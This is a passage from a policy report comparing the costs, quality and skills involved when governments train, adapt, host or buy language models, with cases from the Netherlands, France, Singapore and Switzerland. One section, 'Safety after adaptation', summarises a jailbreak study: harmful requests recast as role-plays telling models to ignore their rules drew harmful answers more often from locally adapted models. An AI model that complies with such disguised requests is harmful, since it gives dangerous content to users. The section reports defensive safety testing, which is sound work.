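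It is also unclear how much officials want a model to have cultural knowledge. When Amsterdam's panel rated ten qualities of a model, knowledge of Dutch culture was among the two lowest. In a similar survey, 429 users of the city's internal chatbot put quality and correct facts first by a wide margin. A caseworker writing to a resident needs the right regulation and a decent tone far more often than the history of the Dutch Revolt.

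#### Safety after adaptation

Chae and colleagues also tested whether the models could be tricked into giving harmful answers. They took ten requests on subjects such as crime and self-harm and rewrote each in 75 ways meant to get around a model's safeguards, for instance as a role-play that tells the model to ignore its rules. Llama3-8B produced harmful answers 15.6 per cent of the time. Models from smaller companies that mainly serve their domestic markets did so between 32 and 74 per cent of the time, and the Thai and Nordic adaptations of Llama did so two to three times as often as Llama itself. Further training on local text can weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into a model.

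The Portuguese results show a similar but smaller effect. Llama 3.3 refused 92 per cent of the inappropriate requests, and the adapted Gervásio refused 87 per cent. Gervásio reached 98 per cent with document search and the filter for off-topic questions, so the added software made up for what the adaptation had lost. But the Lisbon team used plain requests, and the filter may not stop disguised ones.

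This weakness is serious for a public chatbot, because teenagers and journalists will try such tricks soon after launch. It matters less for an internal tool that only caseworkers can use. Any government that adapts a model should at least repeat the original developer's safety tests afterwards. GPT-NL's team, which postponed safety tuning because it lacked data, will also need to test its model for safety.

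### The gap in late 2026

All these comparisons are old, which favours public models. The newest American commercial model in Amsterdam's tests was GPT-5, and the big American companies have replaced their models several times since. The best open-weight models are some months behind the commercial ones. Models that public institutes train from scratch are further behind, because the institutes have less text and computing power and need a new grant for each version. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B, which WATTBA reported on 4 December 2026, is useful to researchers, but it has 9 billion weights, the same size as EuroLLM 9B, which got the lowest mark for facts in Amsterdam's tests.

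The gap matters more for some tasks than others. It is barely noticeable when a model shortens a memo or rewrites a letter. A well-built system using an adapted open model with 70 billion weights matched a commercial product at answering questions from a limited set of official pages, but one using a model with 8 billion weights did not. Long files are harder. The Lisbon system accepts 10,000 tokens at a time, about 7,500 words, which is enough for portal pages but not for a court case. GPT-NL accepts less than half that.

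The gap is widest in work that takes many steps, such as checking a grant application against four registers, writing the software for a new form or searching a ministry's systems for security holes. Small differences in reliability compound with each step, so two models that seem equally good at summarising a letter can perform very differently on a whole case. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake about 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to 36 per cent.

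Commercial models have improved fastest at this kind of work, and South Korea wants its shared platform to do it, but none of the studies here tested it. A government with similar plans has good reason to prefer the strongest open-weight or commercial models. There is little reason yet to expect a model built on GPT-NL's budget to keep up with them.

Amsterdam's researchers also found no Dutch test of document search that uses government data, even though many government applications depend on such search. A ministry can run its own test by giving its real test cases to a hosted model and a commercial one, then having experienced staff mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It should repeat the test every year or so, because officials compare the approved assistant with the tools they use at home, which will keep improving.

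## What training, adapting and buying cost

If a ministry's own tests show little difference between a hosted model and a commercial one, it can choose on price. The costs are hard to compare because they come at different times. A state that trains a model pays before anyone can use it. A state that hosts one pays the same for its machines whether or not officials use them, while a state that buys by the token pays only for what its officials send and receive.

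### The price of a training run

Developers report training effort in GPU-hours. Lu and colleagues collected these figures for 25 models and found prices for a few of them. Olmo 3.1, a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute, took about 1.376 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.75 million, or $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek's V3 cost the same per GPU-hour. The table applies that rate to the public models.

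| Model | Work done | GPU-hours | Final run at $2 an hour | Whole development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Trained from scratch | about 6 million | $12 million | $14–48 million |
| GPT-NL 26B | Trained from scratch | 290,000–380,000 | $0.6–0.8 million | $0.7–3.1 million |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | Adapted from Llama | about 76,000 | $0.15 million | $0.2–0.6 million |

The GPT-NL hours are an estimate. The GPT-NL team's slides give about six weeks for each of the three passes, or 290,000 GPU-hours on 88 processors. Running the processors continuously from mid-June to mid-December would have taken about 380,000. The real number is probably closer to the lower figure, since the run had interruptions.

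The computing needed to train a model depends mainly on how many weights it has and how many tokens it reads, because every token passes through the weights. The three models in the table and Olmo each took about 5,400 to 7,800 GPU-hours per billion weights per trillion tokens. At $2 an hour that is $11,000 to $16,000, which a finance ministry can use as a quick check on any proposal. Lu and colleagues list 1,350 GPU-hours for a smaller SEA-LION model, about an eighth of the amount expected at this rate. The team used eight processors, so 1,350 is probably the number of hours each one ran, not the total.

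The last column of the table covers the work before the final run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. Developers first train small versions to choose their settings, and some attempts fail. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, and faults in the processors or their memory caused more than half of them. A team that has never trained a large model should probably budget near the top of the range. It can save money by copying a published design, as GPT-NL's team did.

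The highest estimate for SEA-LION is slightly below the lowest for GPT-NL, although the SEA-LION model is almost three times as large. Singapore's cost is low because Meta had already paid for the pre-training. Training Llama 3.3 70B, a comparable model, took Meta roughly 7 million GPU-hours, or about $14 million at the same rate.

### People and data

GPT-NL's grant of €13.5 million was worth about $15.6 million at the June 2026 exchange rate. The final run therefore used about 4 or 5 per cent of the grant, and the whole development process used at most 20 per cent.

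Salaries explain much of the rest. If all 25 or so team members worked full time for the 27 months between the grant and the first pilots, at a guessed €100,000 a year each, the team would have cost about €5.6 million. Even at half time, it would have cost several times as much as the final run.

Data also takes people's time. If each of GPT-NL's roughly 10,000 commissioned examples took an hour of work at €50 an hour, again a guess, they cost €500,000 in total, close to the price of six months on 88 processors. Legal checks and filters added to the cost, and publishers will receive a share of the revenue for as long as the model sells.

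Spending less on engineers to buy more processors wastes money. Lu and colleagues report that governments often underestimate the importance of the software that spreads training over thousands of processors, and that good software can easily double efficiency. For Apertus, that would be worth about $6 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly as many tokens as Apertus in less than half the GPU-hours, partly because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. Few engineers have built such a system, and a government cannot buy the software ready-made.

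Lu and colleagues suggest that a government could estimate its budget from the market value of companies that have built models of the quality it wants. Investors value Mistral at more than €21 billion, over 1,500 times GPT-NL's grant. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, such a valuation reflects much more than the model, including the profits investors hope for. It is therefore a poor guide to a public budget, though it suggests that a state cannot compete with Mistral for the price of a few training runs.

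### When owned machines pay off

Most ministries will never train a model, so for them the question is whether to run one on their own machines or pay a company per token. Owning costs a lot at the start and little afterwards, so the answer depends on how long the machines take to pay for themselves:

months to break even = price of the machines ÷ (monthly bill for buying the same tokens − monthly running cost)

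*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to nine open models. In one case, a $15,000 processor runs Llama 3.3 70B and produces about 120 million tokens a month. The same number of tokens from GPT-5 would have cost about $853 a month at September 2025 prices, while electricity for the processor costs about $11 a month, so the processor pays for itself in about 18 months. Models with around 30 billion weights run on a $2,000 graphics card, which by the paper's calculation pays for itself in three months or less.

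The calculation favours owning. It leaves out staff, maintenance and the rest of the server, and assumes that the processor is busy throughout working hours. It treats Llama as a substitute for GPT-5, although Llama scored about 28 per cent lower on the paper's tests. It also assumes two tokens of output for every token of input, but officials who summarise documents use more input than output, and companies charge far less for input. With six tokens of input for each token of output, the 18 months become more than four years. That estimate is somewhat too high, because the local machine processes input faster than it produces output.

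#### A ministry with 10,000 users

The French trial that DITP evaluated gives a realistic level of use, with 10,000 users sending messages at a rate of about a million a year. If an average message includes 3,000 tokens of documents and instructions and the answer is 500 tokens, each message costs just under one cent at GPT-5's September 2025 price ($1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens). The ministry would then pay about $8,750 a year.

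*The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of what it costs to run language models, puts the five-year cost of owning a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $203,000 a year, roughly 23 times the cost of buying the tokens.

The server costs the same however many people use it, so the cost of each message falls as use rises. The table assumes each official sends about two messages a week, as in the trial.

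| Officials with access | Messages a year | Bill when paying per token | Cost of one server | Server cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | $8,750 | $203,000 | 20 cents |
| 100,000 | 10 million | $87,500 | $203,000 | 2 cents |
| 230,000 | 23 million | $201,000 | $203,000 | 0.9 cents |

The server therefore breaks even at about 230,000 officials, or at 10,000 who each send about nine messages every working day. At that point it must generate about 1,800 tokens a second during office hours. Pan and colleagues report 190 tokens a second for one older processor running a 70-billion-weight model, so eight newer ones could probably keep up on average, though perhaps not at peak times. In the Portuguese load test, waiting times grew quickly when many people sent questions at once.

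Two engineers to look after the server, at $100,000 each, would double its yearly cost and the number of users it needs to break even. Using a host with the SecNumCloud label would add 20 to 40 per cent to the cost, according to Cunéo and colleagues. If the price of tokens halves, the number of users needed to break even doubles.

Longer answers, however, favour owning machines. A model that reasons at length before it replies, or an agent that works through a case in many steps, may write 5,000 tokens instead of 500. At that length, a message costs about five cents, and the server breaks even at about 38,000 officials. A government that expects to move from chat to agents therefore has a much stronger financial reason to own machines than one whose staff ask for two summaries a week.

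The main weakness of owning a server is idle time. Offices are open for roughly 1,760 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a server that only answers officials is idle about four-fifths of the time, even if it is busy for every working hour. *The Reasoning Tax* warns that low or irregular use raises the cost of each token and can make a commercial service the better choice. A ministry can use some of the idle time to transcribe recordings or translate archives at night. It can also share the server with other ministries, as Cunéo and colleagues want French ministries to do.

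None of these figures includes the cost of confidentiality. France has taken a middle course, a commercial model on reserved processors, and Cunéo and colleagues report that the licence costs about €300,000 a year for eight processors and 10,000 active users. Since only about a tenth of staff with access use the assistant actively, such a contract can serve nearly 100,000 people. The inspectors estimate that serving one to two million people would cost about €3 million a year, before any renegotiation with Mistral. If a million officials sent messages at the trial's rate, an ordinary paid connection to GPT-5 would cost about €750,000. Keeping the text on reserved machines would therefore cost France a little over €2 million a year more, or about €2 per official, and perhaps more than that if the licence does not include hosting. That is a small sum for a large state, but a town of 20,000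 inhabitants cannot spread its costs this way unless it joins somebody else's contract.

### What France has spent

Cunéo and colleagues also asked French public bodies how much they had spent on AI from 2023 to 2025.

| Body | Spending, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|
| Ministries, without the defence ministry's AI agency | €26.2 million |
| France Travail, the national employment agency | €18.7 million |
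| DINUM, the state's digital directorate | €8.7 million |
| Coordination across public administrations | €0.75 million |

Together this is about €54 million over three years for all kinds of AI, not only language models, and is four times GPT-NL's grant. It also leaves out much of the public sector. Many social security bodies, local authorities and hospitals told the inspectors that they could not afford AI projects. For 2026, DINUM received €1.2 million for processors, hosting and licences, less than it had asked for. Ministries that share its infrastructure added about €1 million.

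The inspectors found that AI projects usually cost more than forecast, and they called the current funding "unsustainable" because it relies on money meant for innovation and start-up costs. A grant can pay for the first server and model, but the ministry then has to pay for licences, electricity and staff from its ordinary budget every year.

The €655 million that Prime Minister Lecornu announced on 16 June 2026 is much larger than these sums, but he did not present it as the budget for the new assistant for officials. According to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), he said the money would support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industry. It belongs to the investment plan France 2030, whereas he presented the assistant as part of the state's digital transformation. News reports nevertheless linked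 the two. Landauro's *France to invest €655 million in AI* (2026) reported the investment and the assistant in one sentence, along with a public health chatbot for the state health insurer and a platform for public data, and Stanciuc called the assistant the headline use of the money.

Most of the €655 million pays for industrial policy rather than a chatbot. The money has to last until 2030, when the programme ends, according to EFE's *Francia invertirá 655 millones de euros adicionales en IA hasta 2030* (2026). If the assistant's licences cost €3 million a year until then, they would come to about 2 per cent of the total.

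The government presented its budget for 2027 on 1 October. *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) reports that the bill has no article on AI and that the €655 million does not clearly appear in it. The money may still be available, because France 2030 runs over several years and part of the sum may sit under general headings. But members of parliament cannot easily check how much of it is new, and in July Valentin had already asked the government to account for its earlier promises on AI.

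### Paying again for every generation

Critics of national models point out that the price of a training run covers only one version, and that commercial providers soon replace theirs. Five generations of a model the size of Apertus would cost about $60 million in final runs, or $72 million to $240 million including development. These figures assume that the model stays the same size, but it would have to grow because the models that officials compare it with are growing.

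Some costs are paid only once. GPT-NL's filters, tokenizer, legal checks and contracts with publishers can be reused for a second version, and an experienced team should need fewer trial runs. The computing needed to reach a given quality also gets cheaper over time. Lu and colleagues point to DeepSeek V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million, roughly a tenth of the cost for earlier models of its class. They conclude that a government might sensibly buy now and build a few years later.

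Salaries are a recurring cost. Keeping GPT-NL's 25 people would cost about €2.5 million a year, by the earlier guess, so salaries alone would use up a second €13.5 million in a little over five years, leaving nothing for processors or newspaper archives. If the state lets the team go between grants, it has to hire and train a new one for the next version.

The objection is weaker against adaptation. Repeating SEA-LION's work on a new open model every year for five years would cost between $0.9 million and $3 million in computing. Buyers also pay repeatedly, and companies can raise their prices once a department depends on them, but the price includes the newer model.

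Lu and colleagues suggest that a state could recover some of the cost by charging companies and heavy users for its model. The GPT-NL project already asks its customers to cover the running costs. But this works only if enough customers prefer the public model to a commercial one, and revenue would be lowest once the model is out of date, just when the state most needs money to replace it.

### Sharing the bill

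Several countries could share the cost of one model. The GPT-NL team seems to expect something like this, since it calls the versions after the first "GPT-EU" in its slides.

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates Latam-GPT, an open model with about 50 billion parameters built on Meta's Llama 3. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) reports that more than 30 Latin American institutions have contributed over 8 terabytes of text, including court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian textbooks. Each country can tune the model for its own purposes, for example on Argentine legal documents or Colombian health records.

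That much text is roughly 2 trillion tokens, and by the rule above, one pass through it would cost between $1.1 million and $1.6 million in computing. Ten countries that split the bill would each save about a million dollars, which is too little to justify much negotiation. They gain more from collecting data together, because no single institution could have gathered court records and schoolbooks from the whole region, and an American company would have had little reason to try.

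Partners that share the text still have to agree on who pays for the next version. Brookings doubts that Latin American institutions can keep up the investment, because the arrangement has to survive changes of government and budget, and the best researchers tend to leave for better-paid jobs elsewhere. It contrasts the project with SEA-LION, which has central management and ample funding. But Singapore led and funded SEA-LION while its neighbours contributed, which is simpler than dividing the cost among several countries.

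EuropAI, a joint project of four governments, comes closer to actually dividing costs. If four governments equally shared the computing costs of a model the size of Apertus, each would pay between $3.6 million and $12 million per generation instead of $14 million to $48 million. If one left, each of the others would pay a third more. Some costs do not shrink, because every country still needs its own examples, safety tests and servers, and someone to judge how well the model writes its language. The four governments also have to agree on how much training text to include in each language, which GPT-NL's team could decide by itself.

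A government can use Apertus without helping to fund it, so a state that contributes to a joint model is paying for a say over its languages, its data rules and when the next version comes out. That say may be worth a few million dollars to a country whose language the open models handle badly, but the expense is harder to justify in France or Germany.

Governments would save more by sharing servers than by sharing a model, judging by the ministry with 10,000 users, whose server cost 23 times as much as the tokens it replaced. Ministries within one state can share servers fairly easily. Sharing between states would put one government's confidential text on another's servers, creating the kind of dependence that many of these projects were meant to avoid.

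## Whether building models keeps skills in the public sector

Computing probably took no more than a fifth of GPT-NL's grant, so the Dutch state paid mostly for people's time. Supporters of national models count what those people learned as part of the return. In Singapore, developing such skills was the main reason to build a model, and by that standard the first SEA-LION could have been a success even if no official had ever used it. But a government benefits only if the knowledge lasts and reaches the ministries that need it.

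### How the skills argument works

Before training a model, a team has to choose the model's size, its tokenizer and how much text it can process at once. No formula gives the right answers, and companies keep many of the best training methods to themselves. Lu and colleagues call what a team loses through inexperience a "design tax". People learn to build models mainly by trial and error.

Knowing how to build models also makes a state a better customer. Someone who has worked on GPT-NL's withdrawal clause for publishers will not believe a supplier that promises to delete one citizen's letter from a finished model, and will have a fair idea of what the supplier's work costs. The French inspectorates want contracts to include "reversibility", the right to take back control of a system, which is of little use unless someone on the staff can run it.

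Lu and colleagues argue that the ability to develop language models builds up over time through hands-on training, working data pipelines, partnerships and lessons from failure. They say a state that waits accumulates "capability debt", and catching up becomes harder even as computing gets cheaper. They recommend modest early investments, such as small training runs and national tests for models, which let a government expand later without committing to that now.

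Nobody has measured capability debt, and several of the researchers who coined the term lead projects that the idea supports. Their own guide also weakens the argument, because they expect open models and published research to make building easier over time. They add that training methods change quickly, so a team's knowledge goes out of date unless it keeps practising. The Dutch project got its grant about a year after Singapore decided to build, borrowed its architecture and training software, and still produced a working model, so a delay of about a year did not prevent the Netherlands from building one.

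### What the builders learned, and from whom

According to CDOTrends' *Singapore Wants To Train Its Sea-Lion AI Model Ethically*, a team of 20 Singaporeans built the first SEA-LION. Computer Weekly reported that training on 256 Nvidia processors took 14 days for the smaller version and 26 for the larger. That comes to about 246,000 GPU-hours, or 4 per cent of what Apertus needed. At $2 an hour, the computing for both versions cost roughly half a million dollars.

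The team rented its processors from Amazon, whose scientists and engineers also advised it, so Singapore gained its in-house skill partly from a foreign supplier. That was a sensible way to learn, but it means that governments with no plans for a national model can get some of the same teaching. A ministry that buys a commercial service could ask for it in the contract.

Singapore has since made training people an explicit aim. *SEA LLM*, from the state research agency A*STAR, describes a two-year, S$70 million programme for models that handle more than text. The programme aims to create a pool of skilled professionals by giving local researchers and engineers money and access to powerful computers.

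In EPFL's *Apertus*, Thomas Schulthess, who directs the Swiss national supercomputing centre, calls the model "a means of strengthening AI expertise across research, society and industry". He does not mention government, which is unsurprising because the model comes from a university project that mainly produces trained people.

GPT-NL's makers talk more about lawful data and independence than about skills. Some of what they learned was legal. Lensink told Computer Weekly that other European states were asking how the partners had organised their cooperation. That may be the least common part of what the team knows, because many companies can train a model but very few have negotiated with a whole country's publishers.

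### Which skills require training from scratch

| Skill | Where a team can learn it | What a government needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model's size, design and tokenizer | Training from scratch, even on a small scale | Planning a national model |
| Keeping a run going on hundreds of processors | Training from scratch, or a large round of continued pre-training | Building or updating a model |
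| Finding, licensing and cleaning text | Any training project | Adapting a model, and judging a supplier's claims about its data |
| Fine-tuning | Adapting an open model | Fitting a model to a task |
| Testing answers | Any project, including a purchase | Choosing a supplier and checking new versions |
| Running a model securely | Hosting any model | Daily service |

Only the first of these skills strictly requires training a model from scratch. SEA-LION's team got some practice at long training runs while adapting its 70-billion-weight model, which took about three weeks on 128 processors.

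Ministries mostly need the skills at the bottom of the table. Amsterdam's researchers tested about 30 models without having to build one, and a data scientist at Britain's trade department helped set up its open models. Cunéo and colleagues report that a German federal agency evaluates open-source and European models so that ministries can choose among them. Even Singapore's government now emphasises other skills. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, the minister asked for "bilingual AI talents", meaning professionals who know both their own field and AI (Tan, 2025).

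Experience of pre-training would matter a great deal if companies stopped publishing their weights, because a state that had trained even a small model could start on a larger one sooner than a state that had only adapted other people's models. But staff learn only part of the job from small runs. Lu and colleagues say that free training software may be good enough for small models but falls well behind commercial systems at the largest scale. The Swiss team, which used up to 4,096 processors at a time, learned things that Singapore's team could not have learned from 40 days on 256.

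Keeping skills in the public sector is therefore a better reason for a small training run every few years than for training a full national model for each new generation of the technology. A government that wants to be able to train large models has to pay for large runs repeatedly and keep the people who know how to do them.

### Whether the people stay

None of these projects appears to have published figures on staff turnover. The best available evidence is the Apertus team page, which in spring 2026 listed five research engineers, 16 students, more than 30 other students and researchers in university laboratories, and 16 former members. Fourteen of the former members had been students, who were expected to leave, and some may now be using their skills elsewhere in Switzerland.

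The other two were pre-training engineers, one of whom had joined Nvidia. The page listed only one pre-training engineer still on the team. These numbers are tiny, and the professors and the supercomputing centre's staff were still there. But pre-training is the skill that is hardest to learn without building a model, and Lu and colleagues warn that losing a single lead architect can delay a project by months or even years.

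In July 2026, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), announced Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and sound, and mentioned a set of 16 smaller models. Martin Jaggi, one of the Apertus project's leaders, said that version 1.5 was not an entirely new model. The release is good evidence that the team can improve a model, but weaker evidence that it could repeat the original training run.

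Switzerland also has a permanent institute for this work, the Swiss National AI Institute, which ETH Zurich and EPFL created with an investment of 20 million, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. But some posts depend on donations. By July 2026, EPFL had hired engineers for the next generation of Apertus with a $1 million award from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder (EPFL, 2026). If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, which is a guess, the award pays for three engineers for a little over two years.

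GPT-NL has had only one grant. Moerel told Computer Weekly that the Netherlands is good at experimenting but reluctant to keep paying afterwards. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government announced that sum for AI infrastructure, safety and support for smaller businesses, but it may not cover the salaries of GPT-NL's team. If the project's funding runs out, team members can probably return to other work at TNO, SURF or the Forensic Institute, so the public sector would keep many of them but lose a group that had learned to train a model together.

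#### Pay and careers

Cunéo and colleagues found that industry pays some experienced specialists in data, information systems and machine learning 40 to 60 per cent more than the French state does. About 160,000 state staff retire each year. A January 2023 report on the state's digital staff, available on Vie publique, found that only permanent civil servants and managers could be promoted, and proposed opening promotion to experts and contract staff. An Assemblée nationale report links hiring on contract to high staff turnover, among other problems, and warns that such turnover can harm public services.

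Besides pay, Cunéo and colleagues list good equipment, clear responsibilities and the prospect of promotion as reasons specialists stay. A government building a national model can compete on equipment, because few employers outside the large AI companies can offer a young engineer thousands of processors to work on.

The inspectors' one success story is SNCF, the state railway company, which retrained its own employees for data jobs. It then needed fewer outside recruits and lost fewer staff. The retraining had nothing to do with building language models, and the inspectors give no figures. Still, the approach makes sense for a ministry that can't match industry's salaries, because it starts with people who have already chosen to work there.

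There is little evidence on what happens to skills when a public AI project fails. The closest case is Albert, the French assistant that the government never rolled out. DINUM kept its infrastructure running and supplied the chat interface for the later trial of Mistral's model. DINUM therefore seems to have kept the ability to run models, although it has not said whether the same people worked on both projects.

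### From the institute to the ministry

A research institute's skills help a ministry only if the ministry's own staff learn them. In the GPT-NL pilots, a TNO team installs the model on each customer's machines and runs the tests, and the customer pays for the team's hours. The ministry gets a working model and some experience of using it, but most of the technical knowledge stays at TNO. The Swiss canton of Ticino goes further and runs its own translation service for sensitive documents on Apertus, but it could have learned the hosting skills this requires with any open model.

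Model builders also pass on what they learn by advising government. TNO could define open and European models for the Dutch interior ministry partly because it had built a model, but having built one also gave it a stake in the definitions. A ministry needs a few people of its own who know enough to question such advice.

Singapore transfers skills more deliberately. AI Singapore's *Pinnacle AI Industry Programme* takes in outside teams for six months. They spend two months on theory and four on SEA-LION projects, then present what they have learned to their managers. Amazon, Google and Nvidia help run it. The programme is for industry, but ministries could second their own staff to a national model team in the same way.

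French ministries have trained relatively few staff in AI. Four of them told the inspectors that they had trained 7,600 civil servants in total, while social security funds had trained about 40,000 staff. Managers had learned very little about running AI projects. Large local authorities without a central staffing plan for AI risked depending on a few key people, and smaller ones often had no specialists. In a small town, one resignation could end a service, regardless of who trained the model. The inspectors suggest that authorities share training and staff planning, which they say has partly made up for such gaps in Britain and Scandinavia.

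### The case for using engineers elsewhere

While engineers are training a national model, they are not improving other public services. DINUM has 250 staff, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. They run the login system for French public services, the state's open data site and its messaging app, among other things. A team the size of GPT-NL's, about 25 people, would take up a tenth of that staff.

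Other uses of AI have already produced results that citizens notice. Staff of the French programme Services Publics+, which collects people's experiences of public services, used AI to search documents, and their average reply time fell from 19 days to three. In the town of Plaisir, near Paris, the share of missed calls fell from 55 to 8 per cent after the municipality introduced a chatbot. Cunéo and colleagues compare figures from before and after each change, so other changes may have helped. Neither service needed a model trained by the state, and GPT-NL's pilots have no published results for comparison.

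This argument assumes that the same engineers would otherwise work on public services, but some would not. The engineer who left Apertus for Nvidia probably never would have, and a national model may keep such people in public employment for a few more years. The assumption is more reasonable for the software developers, data specialists and lawyers whom a model project also needs, because any digital service could use them. A country with strong research universities can draw on people its ministries could not hire, as Switzerland did, but a country without them would be taking engineers from the services that need them most.

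### Officials who stop practising

A separate worry is that officials will lose the ability to write, summarise and judge if a chatbot does it for them. Building a national model does nothing to prevent this. A caseworker's drafting skills would decline as easily with GPT-NL as with ChatGPT, and perhaps more so if the ministry encouraged everyone to use GPT-NL.

In the French trial, 46 per cent of testers at the finance ministries named the loss of knowledge or skills as a risk, according to DITP. That ranked fourth, after errors (76 per cent), leaks of sensitive data (60) and environmental harm (53), and well ahead of job cuts (25). Yet 60.5 per cent of testers thought their skills had improved during the trial. Both views can be right, because someone can get better at instructing a chatbot while getting less practice at writing. These figures are self-reported, and nobody tested the participants'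 unaided writing before and after the trial.

DITP lists 13 "debts", or problems that appear only after AI has saved people time. Some concern understanding and judgement, which gradually weaken when people hand their reasoning to AI. Others concern the extra work of checking what it produces. The two are connected, since an official who no longer writes summaries will find it harder to notice what a summary has left out. DITP also found that 43 per cent of beginners used the assistant for only one kind of task, which may limit their ability to compare and check its answers.

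In the inspectors' survey, the top officials of French ministries agreed that AI was making some of their staff's skills obsolete, but managers of social security bodies and hospitals did not. New recruits may be the most affected. Cunéo and colleagues warn that AI could take over the simple tasks through which beginners in some technical professions become experts. A six-month trial could not have detected this loss of expertise, which would show only years later, when those recruits had to check other people's work.
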